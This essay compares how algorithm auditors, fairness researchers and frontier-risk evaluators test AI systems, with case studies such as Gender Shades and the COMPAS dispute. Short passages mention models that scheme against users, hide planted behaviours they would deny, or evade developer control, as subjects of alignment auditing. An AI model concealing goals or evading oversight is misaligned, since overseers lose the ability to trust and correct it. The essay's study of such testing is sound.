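# How algorithm auditors, fairness researchers and frontier-risk evaluators came to test AI by different rules

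## Three groups that test AI systems, and the words they share

Machine-learning systems screen job applicants, score defendants for bail hearings and choose what people read. The most capable models also write software and answer specialist questions in chemistry and biology. Three groups of people test such systems for a living to find out whether they are fair, lawful or safe. Algorithm auditors test systems already in use to hold their owners to account. Fairness researchers define and measure unequal treatment by models. Frontier-risk evaluators test general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability, known as frontier models, for anything that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as skill at designing a biological weapon. All three groups talk about audits, evaluations, access and independence, but they mean different things by those words, which causes much of the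 friction between them.

### Who belongs to which group

Algorithm auditors include journalists, non-profits and academics. In 2016 ProPublica, a US investigative newsroom, published one of their most cited studies, on software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) lists this study beside work by the Markup (another newsroom), the American Civil Liberties Union, the British legal non-profit Foxglove and independent academics. Consultancies do related work for a fee. The best known are ORCAA (O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing), Eticas and BABL AI.

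Different sources of funding affect what the public gets to see. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) found that foundations and private donors pay for most of the journalism, while the consultancies serve clients, including Airbnb, the hiring-software firm HireVue and the city of Amsterdam. Newsrooms publish what they find, but Luminos.Law, a commercial law firm in the same survey, markets much of its work as "privileged and confidential", so nobody outside can say what its audits changed. Foxglove's results are easier to trace, since its cases helped to overturn the algorithm that graded British school-leavers and to halt another that sorted visa applications.

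Fairness researchers work mostly in universities and in the research departments of technology companies. They publish at computing conferences, especially FAccT (the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society). Their work is close to the first group's, so when Birhane and colleagues counted academic audits, they had to decide which fairness papers to include. They excluded papers that study fairness abstractly, with no aim of holding anyone responsible, and found 341 audits from 2018 to 2022. Even so, of the included studies that tested a product, model or algorithm, 32.5% mention some form of "bias" in their abstracts and only 14% mention "accountability".

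Well-known frontier-risk evaluators include METR, a Californian non-profit funded by donations; Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against the people using them; and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body with an American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their findings appear on their own websites and in system cards, the reports that AI companies release with new models. The evaluators need access to models and documents that only the developer holds. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), companies grant this access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and they can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

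Even within this last group the jobs differ. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI-safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence. METR and the UK institute generate new facts when they test a model for dangerous capabilities, whereas METR analyses someone else's evidence when it reviews a risk report that the AI company Anthropic has written about its own model. Shlegeris finds it "pretty weird" that people so often conflate the two, because they seem to require such different skills.

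The labels for all three groups are approximate, and people cross between them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) has three authors from Apollo and was published at FAccT, the fairness researchers' conference. In the other direction, Miranda Bogen, who founded an AI governance lab at a US civil-society organisation and does not identify as coming from AI safety, gave a talk on auditing to an AI-safety audience.

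### Evaluation, red teaming, benchmark, assurance

That talk, Bogen's *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, is mostly about vocabulary. Bogen's team looked at probably hundreds of assessment efforts in industry, government and academia and found people using "audit", "evaluation" and "red teaming" sometimes as synonyms and sometimes for very different activities. The worry is that a legislature can require "red teaming" and get something other than what it wanted.

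Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. They use "verification" only for confirming a particular claim, such as how much computing power a training run used, and "assessment" for both evaluation and verification. In their scheme, an audit is a systematic, evidence-based assessment.

Red teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find out how it fails. Bogen distinguishes two versions. In one, a varied group of people probes the system without a fixed list of harms, hoping to find problems nobody had foreseen. In the other, specialists use a particular line of attack to test for a particular risk. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It falls at the narrow end of Bogen's scale, where a test yields a number or a true-or-false answer. A benchmark can show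 that one model scores higher than another, but it will not find harms its designers never thought of.

"Assurance" comes from accounting and product safety, and governments favor the term. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) uses it for ways to measure, evaluate and communicate how trustworthy an AI system is, and treats auditing as one specialism within a wider profession. It estimates that the British AI assurance market had more than 524 companies and generated about £1.01 billion of value added in 2024, and that third-party providers made up a relatively small part of the total.

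### Three meanings of "audit"

Algorithm auditors tend to use a definition from Birhane and colleagues, in which an audit is an independent assessment of a named target against stated expectations, with accountability as its purpose. "Independent" means separate from the engineers who built the system, though a sufficiently separate team in the same company can qualify. The target must be concrete, usually a deployed product or a close stand-in for one. The expectations may be as exact as a legal threshold or as loose as a moral principle. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, adopt the same definition and put the most emphasis on accountability, arguing that even a thorough performance analysis does not complete an audit, because the organisation must then face consequences or otherwise act on the result. Citing a weak audit can make a poor system look sound,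 which critics call audit washing.

Brundage and colleagues published a different definition in January 2026. In frontier AI auditing, as they define it, a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information rigorously checks a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. The audit covers the whole company, including its information security and the models it uses only internally.

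ProPublica's investigation meets every condition of the first definition. Outsiders examined a named product, found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as future offenders more often than white ones, and published the result so that somebody would have to answer for it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) uses the investigation as its example of an AI audit. It would not count as one under the January 2026 definition, because the reporters had no privileged access to the company. Frontier auditors, on the other hand, might send their full report to the company's board and give the public only a redacted summary. Whether Jin and colleagues would call that an audit depends on what happens to the company afterwards.

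There is a good case for each definition. The accountability definition covers testing that a system's owner never agreed to, which matters because owners with something to hide are the least likely to agree. A frontier audit needs the company's cooperation, or a law that compels it. But some of the most important facts about a frontier model can't be seen from outside the company. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer may use its most dangerous systems only internally, and that it has good reason to keep some details secret, such as how a model might assist a chemical attack. Their audit is meant to let investors, insurers and the public rely on a conclusion without seeing all the evidence for it.

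Algorithm auditors don't agree among themselves either. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), who are practitioners at BABL AI, model their "criterion audit" on financial auditing. An outside auditor decides whether a system meets each requirement of a law or standard. They require formal access, and hold that critical testing by outsiders without it is not an audit in the conventional sense. They also observe that journalists seldom call their own work an audit, preferring "analysis" or "investigation". The people who call ProPublica's work an audit are mostly academics.

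The third meaning is newer and belongs to AI-safety research. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes "alignment auditing" as the investigation of AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours, and introduces 56 models with planted behaviours for auditors to practise on. Auditors try to find out what goals or habits a model has picked up in training, including any that it would deny if asked. The model itself is under suspicion, and the auditor may well work for the company that made it. The auditor may also be an AI system.

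### What the tester can see, and whom the tester works for

Casper and colleagues borrow their classification of access from software security, and explaining it requires four terms. A model's weights are the numbers set during training. Its activations are the intermediate values it computes while processing an input, and its gradients show how a small change in an input or a weight would change the result. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model.

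| Access | What the tester gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Test sets, hand-written attacks, large numbers of repeated queries |
| Grey-box | Some internal signals, such as the probability of each possible next word | Attacks guided by those signals |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, with freedom to alter the model | Stronger automated attacks, study of internal mechanisms, fine-tuning to bring out dormant abilities |
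| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documentation, deployment details, the developer's own test results | Checks on how the developer built the system, and better-aimed tests |

Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which testers may run any procedure they like on the model but cannot copy its weights. The definitions of these categories vary between papers. Brundage and colleagues include training data in white-box access, Casper and colleagues count it as "outside-the-box" access, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says that white-box access typically does not include it. An auditor who reports "white-box access" therefore has to say what it included.

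The other classification is by the tester's relation to the developer. In a first-party audit, the developer tests its own system. In a second-party audit, a contractor or customer tests it. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls audits by contractors "audits-as-a-service" and includes the Big Four accounting firms among the sellers. In a third-party audit, the tester neither built nor bought the system, and algorithm auditors usually add that it must have no contract with the developer.

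That last condition is disputed. Two academics, Wilson and Mislove, examined the code of pymetrics, which sells candidate-screening software, and tested it on deliberately biased data. The company funded the study, several of its employees were co-authors, and pymetrics advertised the result as a "third-party audit". *Who Audits the Auditors?* recounts that many members of the FAccT community objected in an open letter. Lam and colleagues count an auditor as independent even when the audited firm pays, provided there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest, as is normal in finance. Raji and colleagues (2022), however, argue in *Outsider Oversight* that finance and other industries offer clear precedents for auditors being compromised by the firms that select, pay or employ them. Many frontier-risk evaluators describe themselves as third parties while working under agreements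 with developers, although some of that work is second-party on the strict definition.

### An illustration: one model, 2,000 job applicants

The following case is invented. A retailer receives 2,000 applications, 1,200 from men and 800 from women. It instructs a general-purpose model from a leading AI company to read each application and score the applicant's suitability from 0 to 100. It then interviews the 200 applicants who score highest, of whom 144 are men and 56 are women.

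An algorithm auditor would ask whether the retailer's process disadvantages a group that the law protects, and who has to put it right. An auditor with the selection records could start by comparing interview rates, which are 12% for men and 7% for women. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of about 0.58, well under the 0.8 used as a warning threshold in American employment practice. New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent audits that use this kind of figure to assess hiring tools. An auditor from BABL AI might not calculate the ratio at all, since Lam and colleagues prefer to check evidence that the client has prepared. A newsroom without the records could submit matched applications that differ only in the applicant's name. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes AI systems as well suited to such testing, because anyone can query them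 repeatedly and their answers reflect how they behave in practice. That holds only if the newsroom has the retailer's exact instruction and the same version of the model, which it probably doesn't. With either method, the auditor would accept a documented disparity, or its absence, in this system at this employer as an answer, and would expect the retailer to act on the finding.

A fairness researcher would first ask what the score measures. "Suitability" might track skill at the job, or fluent prose and an unbroken work history. To find out, the researcher would want to compare scores with later job performance, but rejected applicants have no performance to record. Repeating the test with other models and other instructions would help show whether the pattern is specific to this retailer or common to the technology. The researcher would report an estimate with a margin of error, tied to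 a stated definition of fairness. A good impact ratio would not prove the system fair because, as Casper and colleagues note, a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased.

The frontier-risk evaluator would pay little attention to the retailer. Brundage and colleagues expressly exclude companies that only deploy other firms' models. They list biased outputs as a form of unintended behaviour, but only where the bias is serious enough to risk large-scale harm. Bias at one retailer would not meet that threshold, though bias in a model ranking applicants for thousands of employers might. The evaluator wants to know whether the underlying model could help someone mount a cyberattack, for example, or could itself evade its developer's control. To find out, the evaluator needs a version without the usual refusals, the ability to fine-tune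 it, and the developer's internal records. An acceptable answer would be that strong efforts to draw out a dangerous ability had failed, or that the evidence supported the developer's safety claims at a stated level of confidence. An alignment auditor might also check whether training had left the model with a hidden habit, such as favouring applicants who praise its maker.

Brundage and colleagues write that an audit of a company like the retailer would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model, and they want sector-specific and deployment-level checks alongside their own. But nobody in the example is responsible for connecting these checks. If the AI company updates its model next month, the retailer's impact ratio will describe a system that no longer exists, and the frontier evaluator, who was testing for something else, would have no reason to tell the applicants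 about the change.

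## Outsiders test deployed systems for discrimination, 2013 to 2019

### Paired testing of landlords and employers

Algorithm auditors took their method from earlier civil-rights work. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development set out to measure racial discrimination in housing. Landlords were unlikely to admit to it, so the economists sent testers who posed as applicants and were matched on everything relevant except race. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, trace online audits back to these studies. They point out that this kind of "audit study" is a field experiment, unlike an accountant's audit.

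Employment researchers do much the same by post. They send employers résumés showing equal education and experience, with names such as "Emily" or "Lakisha" assigned at random. In 2003 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that, in one such experiment, résumés with white-sounding names drew 50% more invitations to interview than those with Black-sounding names.

If Emily and Lakisha were real applicants, an employer might prefer one of them for many reasons, such as a better school or a warmer reference. A researcher who writes both résumés removes those reasons. Assigning the names at random spreads any remaining differences about equally between them over many trials. If the gap in replies is then larger than chance would produce, the name must have caused it. The researcher doesn't need the employers' cooperation or a theory of what they were thinking. The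 test must be secret, though, because an employer who spotted it could answer both applications alike. The results are plain percentages, which Sandvig and colleagues attribute to the method's use in court, where audit studies are meant to be so simple that "even a lawyer or judge can understand them".

The method has limits. A name can suggest class or age as well as race, so the test measures the response to the name rather than to race alone. Two human testers always differ in more than one way, and they may provoke the treatment they expect. A gap in replies doesn't show whether an employer acted from dislike, habit or a guess about what customers want. The results also apply only to the stage tested, so equal invitations to interview would not show whether pay was equal.

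Paired testing also breaks the usual rules of research ethics. The subjects never consent, they lose time answering fictitious people, and the researcher is trying to show that some of them behave badly or illegally. Scholars have accepted this because the evidence is valuable, but they are less forgiving when the question is trivial. In 2001 a business professor at Columbia University sent New York restaurants invented complaints of food poisoning to study customer service. His dean called it "an egregious error in judgment", and the owners of two dozen restaurants sued.

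### Names and arrest advertisements

One of the earliest well-known online studies began when a search for the researcher's own name, Latanya Sweeney, brought up an advertisement implying that she might have an arrest record. Sweeney, a professor at Harvard, paid the advertiser, a background-check company called Instant Checkmate, and found that it had no such record for her. Searches for three women called Jill brought up neutral advertisements from the same company, although its database held arrest records under all three names.

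To see whether this was a pattern, Sweeney collected 2,184 full names of real people online. Each had a first name that American parents had given mostly to black babies or mostly to white babies. Where she could find photographs, 88% of the people with "black" names appeared black and 96% of those with "white" names appeared white. In the autumn of 2012 she searched for every name on Google.com and on the news site Reuters.com, which carried ads supplied by Google. She cleared the browser's stored data before each search so earlier searches would not affect the result.

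Instant Checkmate advertised almost equally often against both sets of names, but the wording differed. On Reuters.com, the word "arrest" appeared in 291 of its 488 advertisements for black-identifying names (60%) and in 308 of 638 for white-identifying names (48%). Sweeney put the probability of such a difference occurring by chance at under 0.1%. She then borrowed the impact ratio from employment law, treating a neutral advertisement as the favourable outcome. Black-identifying names received one 40% of the time and white-identifying names 52%, a ratio of about 0.77, just under the 0.8 threshold. On Google.com the ratio was only 0.40, but that figure is based on just 66 advertisements for white-identifying names. Some names were exceptions, including the white-identifying "Dustin", which drew arrest wording 81% of the time, and the black-identifying "Imani", which drew neutral wording 75%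 of the time.

Sweeney could not determine the cause. An advertiser may give Google several wordings for the same search, and Google's system gradually shows more of whichever wording attracts more clicks. Instant Checkmate could have supplied harsher texts for black-identifying names, or it could have supplied the same texts for every name and people clicked on "arrest" more often when the name sounded black. The company told Sweeney that it grouped its texts by last name, regardless of first name. Privacy International's *Embedded racism determines online advertising placement* records that both companies denied racial profiling, and that finding the cause would take more insight into the advertising system than Google was willing to grant. Sweeney proposed that, whatever the cause, Google could compute the impact ratio continuously and hold back some of the arrest advertisements whenever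 the ratio fell too low.

In her acknowledgements she thanks two of Harvard's lawyers for making publication possible "in the face of legal threats".

### Five designs for auditing a platform

Sandvig and colleagues turned such one-off investigations into a general programme in 2014. They start with SABRE, an airline booking system owned by American Airlines that listed American's flights ahead of better ones. Robert Crandall, the airline's president, told the US Congress that this was the whole point of building it. In 1984 a federal regulator ordered that anyone who asked be shown the ranking criteria. Sandvig and colleagues conclude that virtually any algorithm may deserve scrutiny, and they describe five ways to scrutinise one.

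| Design | What the auditor does | Main strength | Legal risk in the US, as of 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the algorithm | Leaves the platform undisturbed | Low, but the owner must disclose the code or a law must compel it |
| Noninvasive user audit | Asks users what they saw, or collects their results with permission | Leaves the platform undisturbed | Low |
| Scraping audit | Runs a script that sends many queries and saves the answers | Gathers public information at scale | High: probable breach of the site's terms and of computer-fraud law |
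| Sock-puppet audit | Runs programs that pose as users, often with false accounts | Controls exactly which trait varies | High: as for scraping, and the owner may claim that false data did harm |
| Crowdsourced audit | Pays or recruits many people to use the site as instructed | Controls the test while using real people | Low |

Sandvig and colleagues doubt that the code audit would be the best of the five even if companies allowed it. No engineer writes a line telling the program to discriminate if the user is not white, and the harm may arise only when the code runs on particular data. The discussion site Reddit had published part of its ranking code, and expert programmers still disagreed in public about what it did. Full disclosure also helps spammers. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale had proposed giving the code to trusted experts in escrow. Sandvig and colleagues call the idea noble,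 but it would not make the code easier to interpret.

User surveys and scraping don't assign anything at random, so if poorer users see worse search results, the platform's treatment of them is only one possible explanation. Surveys also depend on people's memory and honesty, and self-reports on sensitive matters can be wrong up to half the time. A sock-puppet audit comes closest to the résumé experiment, because the researcher can create two users who differ in only one respect. In 2014, Sandvig and colleagues judged this method too legally risky for most purposes, because programming a computer to act like a person might break the law. They preferred crowdsourcing because paying people to run the same tests was probably legal, though they admitted that the distinction was absurd. *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets*, by Asplund, Eslami and colleagues (2020),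 later used sock puppets to test housing websites, the online counterpart of the 1970s studies.

Moving online also changed whom an audit was about. The housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, so no individual landlord mattered much. A study of search engines in a country where Google handles 98% of searches is in effect a study of Google. Sandvig and colleagues therefore compare algorithm audits to investigative reporting and prosecution. They expect these audits to have an "inherently oppositional character" and to meet organised resistance from companies, especially guilty ones, though a company with nothing to hide might agree to a test for the publicity. Auditors came to assume by default that the company was an adversary. Their reasons were as much methodological as political, since a platform that can recognise its testers can treat them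 better than everyone else.

### The computer-fraud statute

The legal risk in the United States came mainly from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), an anti-hacking law from the 1980s. It makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. Job sites commonly forbid false information in their terms of service. If breaking those terms counts as unauthorised access, a researcher who submits an invented résumé to a job site commits a federal crime, even though sending one on paper is acceptable research. One researcher who co-wrote *Auditing Algorithms* had received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly illegal.

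In June 2016 Sandvig and his co-author Karrie Karahalios sued the government without waiting to be prosecuted. Their fellow plaintiffs were a non-profit journalism group and Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, the computer scientists who examined pymetrics. The plaintiffs argued that the law violated their right to free speech. Wilson and Mislove wanted to post fictitious job-seekers and vacancies on sites such as LinkedIn and Monster and check whether race, gender or age affected how the sites ranked candidates. Each profile and vacancy would carry a notice that it was not real, so that people would not be misled. The notices would not spoil the experiment, because it tested the ranking algorithm.

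The government replied that nobody was in real danger of prosecution. A senior Justice Department official did not expect such a prosecution, but testified that one was not "impossible". Mislove testified that he worried about exposing students to criminal charges. The judge found the threat credible enough for the lawsuit to continue.

In March 2020, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, the US District Court for the District of Columbia held that breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the CFAA. The judge reasoned that few people read such terms and companies change them at will, so they don't adequately warn people of criminal liability. He also objected to letting every website owner define crimes. Because the planned research was legal, the court saw no need to decide the free-speech question and dismissed the case as moot. *Another Court Significantly Limits the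 Scope of Criminal CFAA* (2020), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, still counts the outcome as a win for the researchers.

It was a narrow win. ZwillGen's *DC Court Ruling Reduces Webscraping Risk* (2020), a law firm's note, notes that the decision does not bind courts elsewhere. The court also issued no order preventing a prosecution, so the plaintiffs appealed. In June 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled in another case, *Van Buren v. United States*, that the statute does not cover someone who has authorised access to a computer and uses it improperly. According to ACLU of DC's *Sandvig v. Barr*, a case history by the plaintiffs' lawyers, the Supreme Court mentioned the researchers' case as an example. The plaintiffs took this as confirming their victory and dropped the appeal.

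After the 2020 ruling, a company could still sue a tester under other laws. It could also send a letter ordering the tester to stay away, and the judge declined to decide whether visits after such a letter would be unauthorised. Bypassing a password barrier without permission remained legally risky. The ruling also did not require platforms to keep testers' accounts open, which partly explains later safe-harbour proposals.

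### Gender Shades

The most influential audit of the period, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested commercial services that software developers use to add face analysis to their products. The auditors could submit photographs as an ordinary developer would, without false accounts on a consumer website, and record whether each service labeled a face male or female.

Joy Buolamwini, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had earlier found that face-analysis software failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. The standard test sets were unlikely to reveal such a fault, because people with lighter skin made up 79.6% of one widely used set and 86.2% of another. Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru therefore built a new set from the official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries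 with many women in parliament.

The researchers classified the faces by skin type because racial categories vary between countries and cover a wide range of skin tones. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to assess the risk of skin cancer. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. The researchers inferred gender from names, titles and appearance. They used only two gender categories because the companies did, and acknowledged that this leaves out transgender people. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the set, darker-skinned men 25.0%, lighter-skinned women 23.3% and lighter-skinned men 30.3%.

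In April and May 2017 they tested services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a brand of the Chinese company Megvii. These are the percentages of faces that each service mislabelled:

| Service | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

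Overall accuracy, which ranged from 88% to 94% across the three services, hid large differences between groups. Darker-skinned women accounted for more than 60% of each service's errors. Two of the services mislabelled the gender of about a third of these women, while random guessing would mislabel half. Averages by gender or skin type alone would also have hidden part of the pattern. Face++ was slightly more accurate on darker-skinned men than on any other group, so dark skin alone did not explain its errors.

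Unlike a paired test, the set contained no faces that were identical apart from skin tone, and nearly all the lighter-skinned people sat in European parliaments, which tended to publish sharper photographs. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the 437 South African members, whose photographs were of good and consistent quality and whose skin tones varied widely. The error rates for darker-skinned women hardly changed: 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM. Every one of Microsoft's errors in this group was a darker-skinned woman. The comparison is a little fragile, because the group contained only about 27 lighter-skinned women, but it makes photograph quality an unlikely explanation for the whole gap. The researchers said that skin tone might matter in itself, or might go along with facial shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the companies'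 training data, which none of the companies had described.

The parliamentarians were not harmed, but the study mattered because face analysis was harming other people, and Buolamwini later made that case to Congress. The *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019) describes William Fambrough, a driver who was suing Uber for $227,033. He said that the company's identity check did not recognise his selfies because he was Black, and that Uber then deactivated his account. A transgender driver reported more than 100 identity checks in 18 months. These cases involve matching a face to a stored photograph, a different task from the one in *Gender Shades*, so they are not consequences of the errors in the table. But they illustrate how auditors of the period thought about harm, as something that had already happened to identifiable people along lines that civil-rights law already recognised. ProPublica's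 study of reoffending scores, soon the subject of a long dispute over how to define fairness, also examined people whom the software had already scored.

### Whether publicity changed the products

Newsrooms and academics can't order a recall, so they relied on embarrassing companies. In December 2017 the *Gender Shades* team sent the paper to the three companies with the company names removed, and in February 2018 they released it publicly with the names restored. Security researchers follow a similar sequence when they find a flaw in software. Because the study named three competitors at once, each company also knew that its rivals might fix the problem first.

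Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, tested what effect this had. In August 2018 they ran the same faces through the three services again, and also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not covered. The original three companies had all released new versions, IBM 66 days after receiving the paper and the other two after about 190 days. Their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. The gap was 31.4 points at Amazon and 22.5 at Kairos.

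The follow-up is good evidence that naming companies works, but it falls short of proof, though people often treat it as proof. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos on these faces in 2017, so nobody knows whether they had improved by 2018, or by how much. The follow-up shows that these unnamed companies did worse than Microsoft and Face++ in 2018, not that they had improved less. It also covered only five companies, and the researchers had not chosen at random which to name. The best evidence that the audit caused the changes is that IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions.

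It was unclear whether the products had become fairer in general, because a company could tune its service to do well on this kind of photograph and little else, although the researchers had not given the companies the face set. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, but it counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. Better gender labelling also had not solved the problem of racial disparities in face matching. A US government study in 2019 tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on confirming that two photographs show the same person, and some wrongly declared a match 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African-American faces as for white faces.

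Under pressure for better data, IBM assembled a more diverse collection of faces from Flickr photographs whose owners had never agreed to such a use. Privacy law later restricted the auditors too. *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* explains that the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, will no longer distribute the parliamentary photographs because EU data-protection law now covers many of them. The League has instead released the services' original outputs, so outsiders can recheck the arithmetic but can't easily run the same test on a new product.

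In June 2020 IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft ruled out sales to police until Congress passed a law. The immediate cause was a wave of racial-justice protests across the United States, though campaigners and legislators had been citing *Gender Shades* for two years. Birhane and colleagues describe product recalls, redesigns, bans and similar results of audits as fairly uncommon, and note that auditors without a contract are vulnerable to retaliation. Buolamwini had told Congress of "corporate hostility" after publishing, and did not think publicity was enough. She asked for outside testing of hiring systems, together with regulators who can impose consequences.

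### The objection about causes

Critics of outside testing rightly object that an auditor who sees only inputs and outputs can show that something is wrong without learning why, and the reason often determines who should fix it and how. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) had this problem when they found that job advertisements from a career-coaching firm, the Barrett Group, went disproportionately to men. The firm's president was not sure how that had happened, but suggested that its preference for experienced executives over 45, earning more than $100,000 a year, might have led Google's algorithms to favor men. Google answered that advertisers can choose whom to reach, within its policies. CMU's *Discrimination and Opacity in Online Behavioral Advertising* reports both replies, which could both be true and leave nobody clearly responsible. A repair that satisfies the auditor's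 test may also leave the cause inside the system in place.

Auditors can answer that discrimination law often does not require a cause in this sense. The American adverse-impact test, the source of the impact ratio, applies whether or not anyone intended the difference. Black tenants do not have to explain a landlord's psychology before challenging his refusal to rent to them. Auditors can add that the company should explain an outsider's finding, since its code, training data and engineers make it best able to do so. Microsoft cut its error rate for darker-skinned women almost to nothing in about six months, although Buolamwini and Gebru had never seen its training data. Bandy's *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of academic algorithm audits, describes auditing more modestly, as a diagnostic tool within a larger research effort.

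I find no flaw in this reply where one company controls the whole system and wants the problem gone.

Outside testing is weaker where responsibility is split, as in Sweeney's study. Instant Checkmate wrote the advertisements, and Google's system chose among them based on the public's clicks. Her figures established that the disparity existed, but not which company needed to correct something.

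## Fairness researchers turn from metrics to measurement, 2016 to 2021

### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 ProPublica published its study of COMPAS, which Northpointe sold to American courts. COMPAS rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, based on 137 questions that defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. ProPublica reported that Northpointe would not disclose the calculation, so the reporters studied the scores. Florida has strong open-records laws, and the Broward County Sheriff's Office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014.

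*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that ProPublica's reporters kept only the people whom the county had scored before trial, matched them to court records by name and date of birth, and looked for a new arrest within two years. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 "low". The reporters treated any higher score as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and counted how often that prediction was correct.

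| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |

Among people with no new arrest, 45% of the Black defendants had received a higher score, compared with 23% of the white defendants. Among those who were arrested again, 28% of the Black defendants had received a low score, compared with 48% of the white defendants. Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score after the reporters adjusted for sex, actual reoffending, and differences in age and criminal record that might have explained some of the gap.

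Northpointe replied that the scores were equally predictive for both groups. Among defendants with higher scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again, so a judge could read the score in much the same way for either group. The company called the uneven error rates "a natural consequence" of applying unbiased rules to groups whose scores are distributed differently, and said these rates were of no practical use to people working in criminal justice. In its online *Response to ProPublica*, equivant, which now markets the product, "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias.

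ProPublica answered that a defendant wants to know instead how likely the software is to label someone who will not reoffend as high risk. The statistician Andrew Gelman told its reporters that a score could be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's.

Both calculations were correct and used the counts in the table. Northpointe divided by the number of people with higher scores, and ProPublica divided by the number of people who had no new arrest.

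### Why one score could not pass both tests

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained the conflict with four quantities, each of which describes one group of defendants:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people flagged as high-risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score fails to flag.
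- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score flags.

Northpointe's test, known as predictive parity, requires the same PPV in both groups. ProPublica's test, error-rate balance, requires the same FPR and the same FNR. But the four quantities are not independent of each other:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

This follows from counting. In a group of N people, Np reoffend, and the score correctly flags Np(1−FNR) of them. Correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags, so there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one. Multiplying the two expressions gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the N(1−p) people who do not reoffend gives the false-positive rate.

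Suppose a score has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35 in each of two groups of 3,000 people, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.4.

| | Group A (p = 0.5) | Group B (p = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| Reoffenders flagged (65%) | 975 | 780 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 650 | 520 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| People who do not reoffend | 1,500 | 1,800 |
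| False-positive rate | 43% | 29% |

The two groups differ only in their base rates of reoffending. Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the score flags the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet people in group A who will not reoffend are 50 percent more likely to be flagged than such people in group B.

In the Broward County data the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so any cut-off that satisfied Northpointe's test had to produce unequal errors of some kind. But the gap ProPublica found, with false-positive rates of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, was not entirely unavoidable. If the white defendants had kept their own base rate but had the Black defendants' PPV and FNR, the formula would give them a false-positive rate of about 27%. By this calculation, the base rates account for most of the gap, and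 differences in how the score performed account for the rest.

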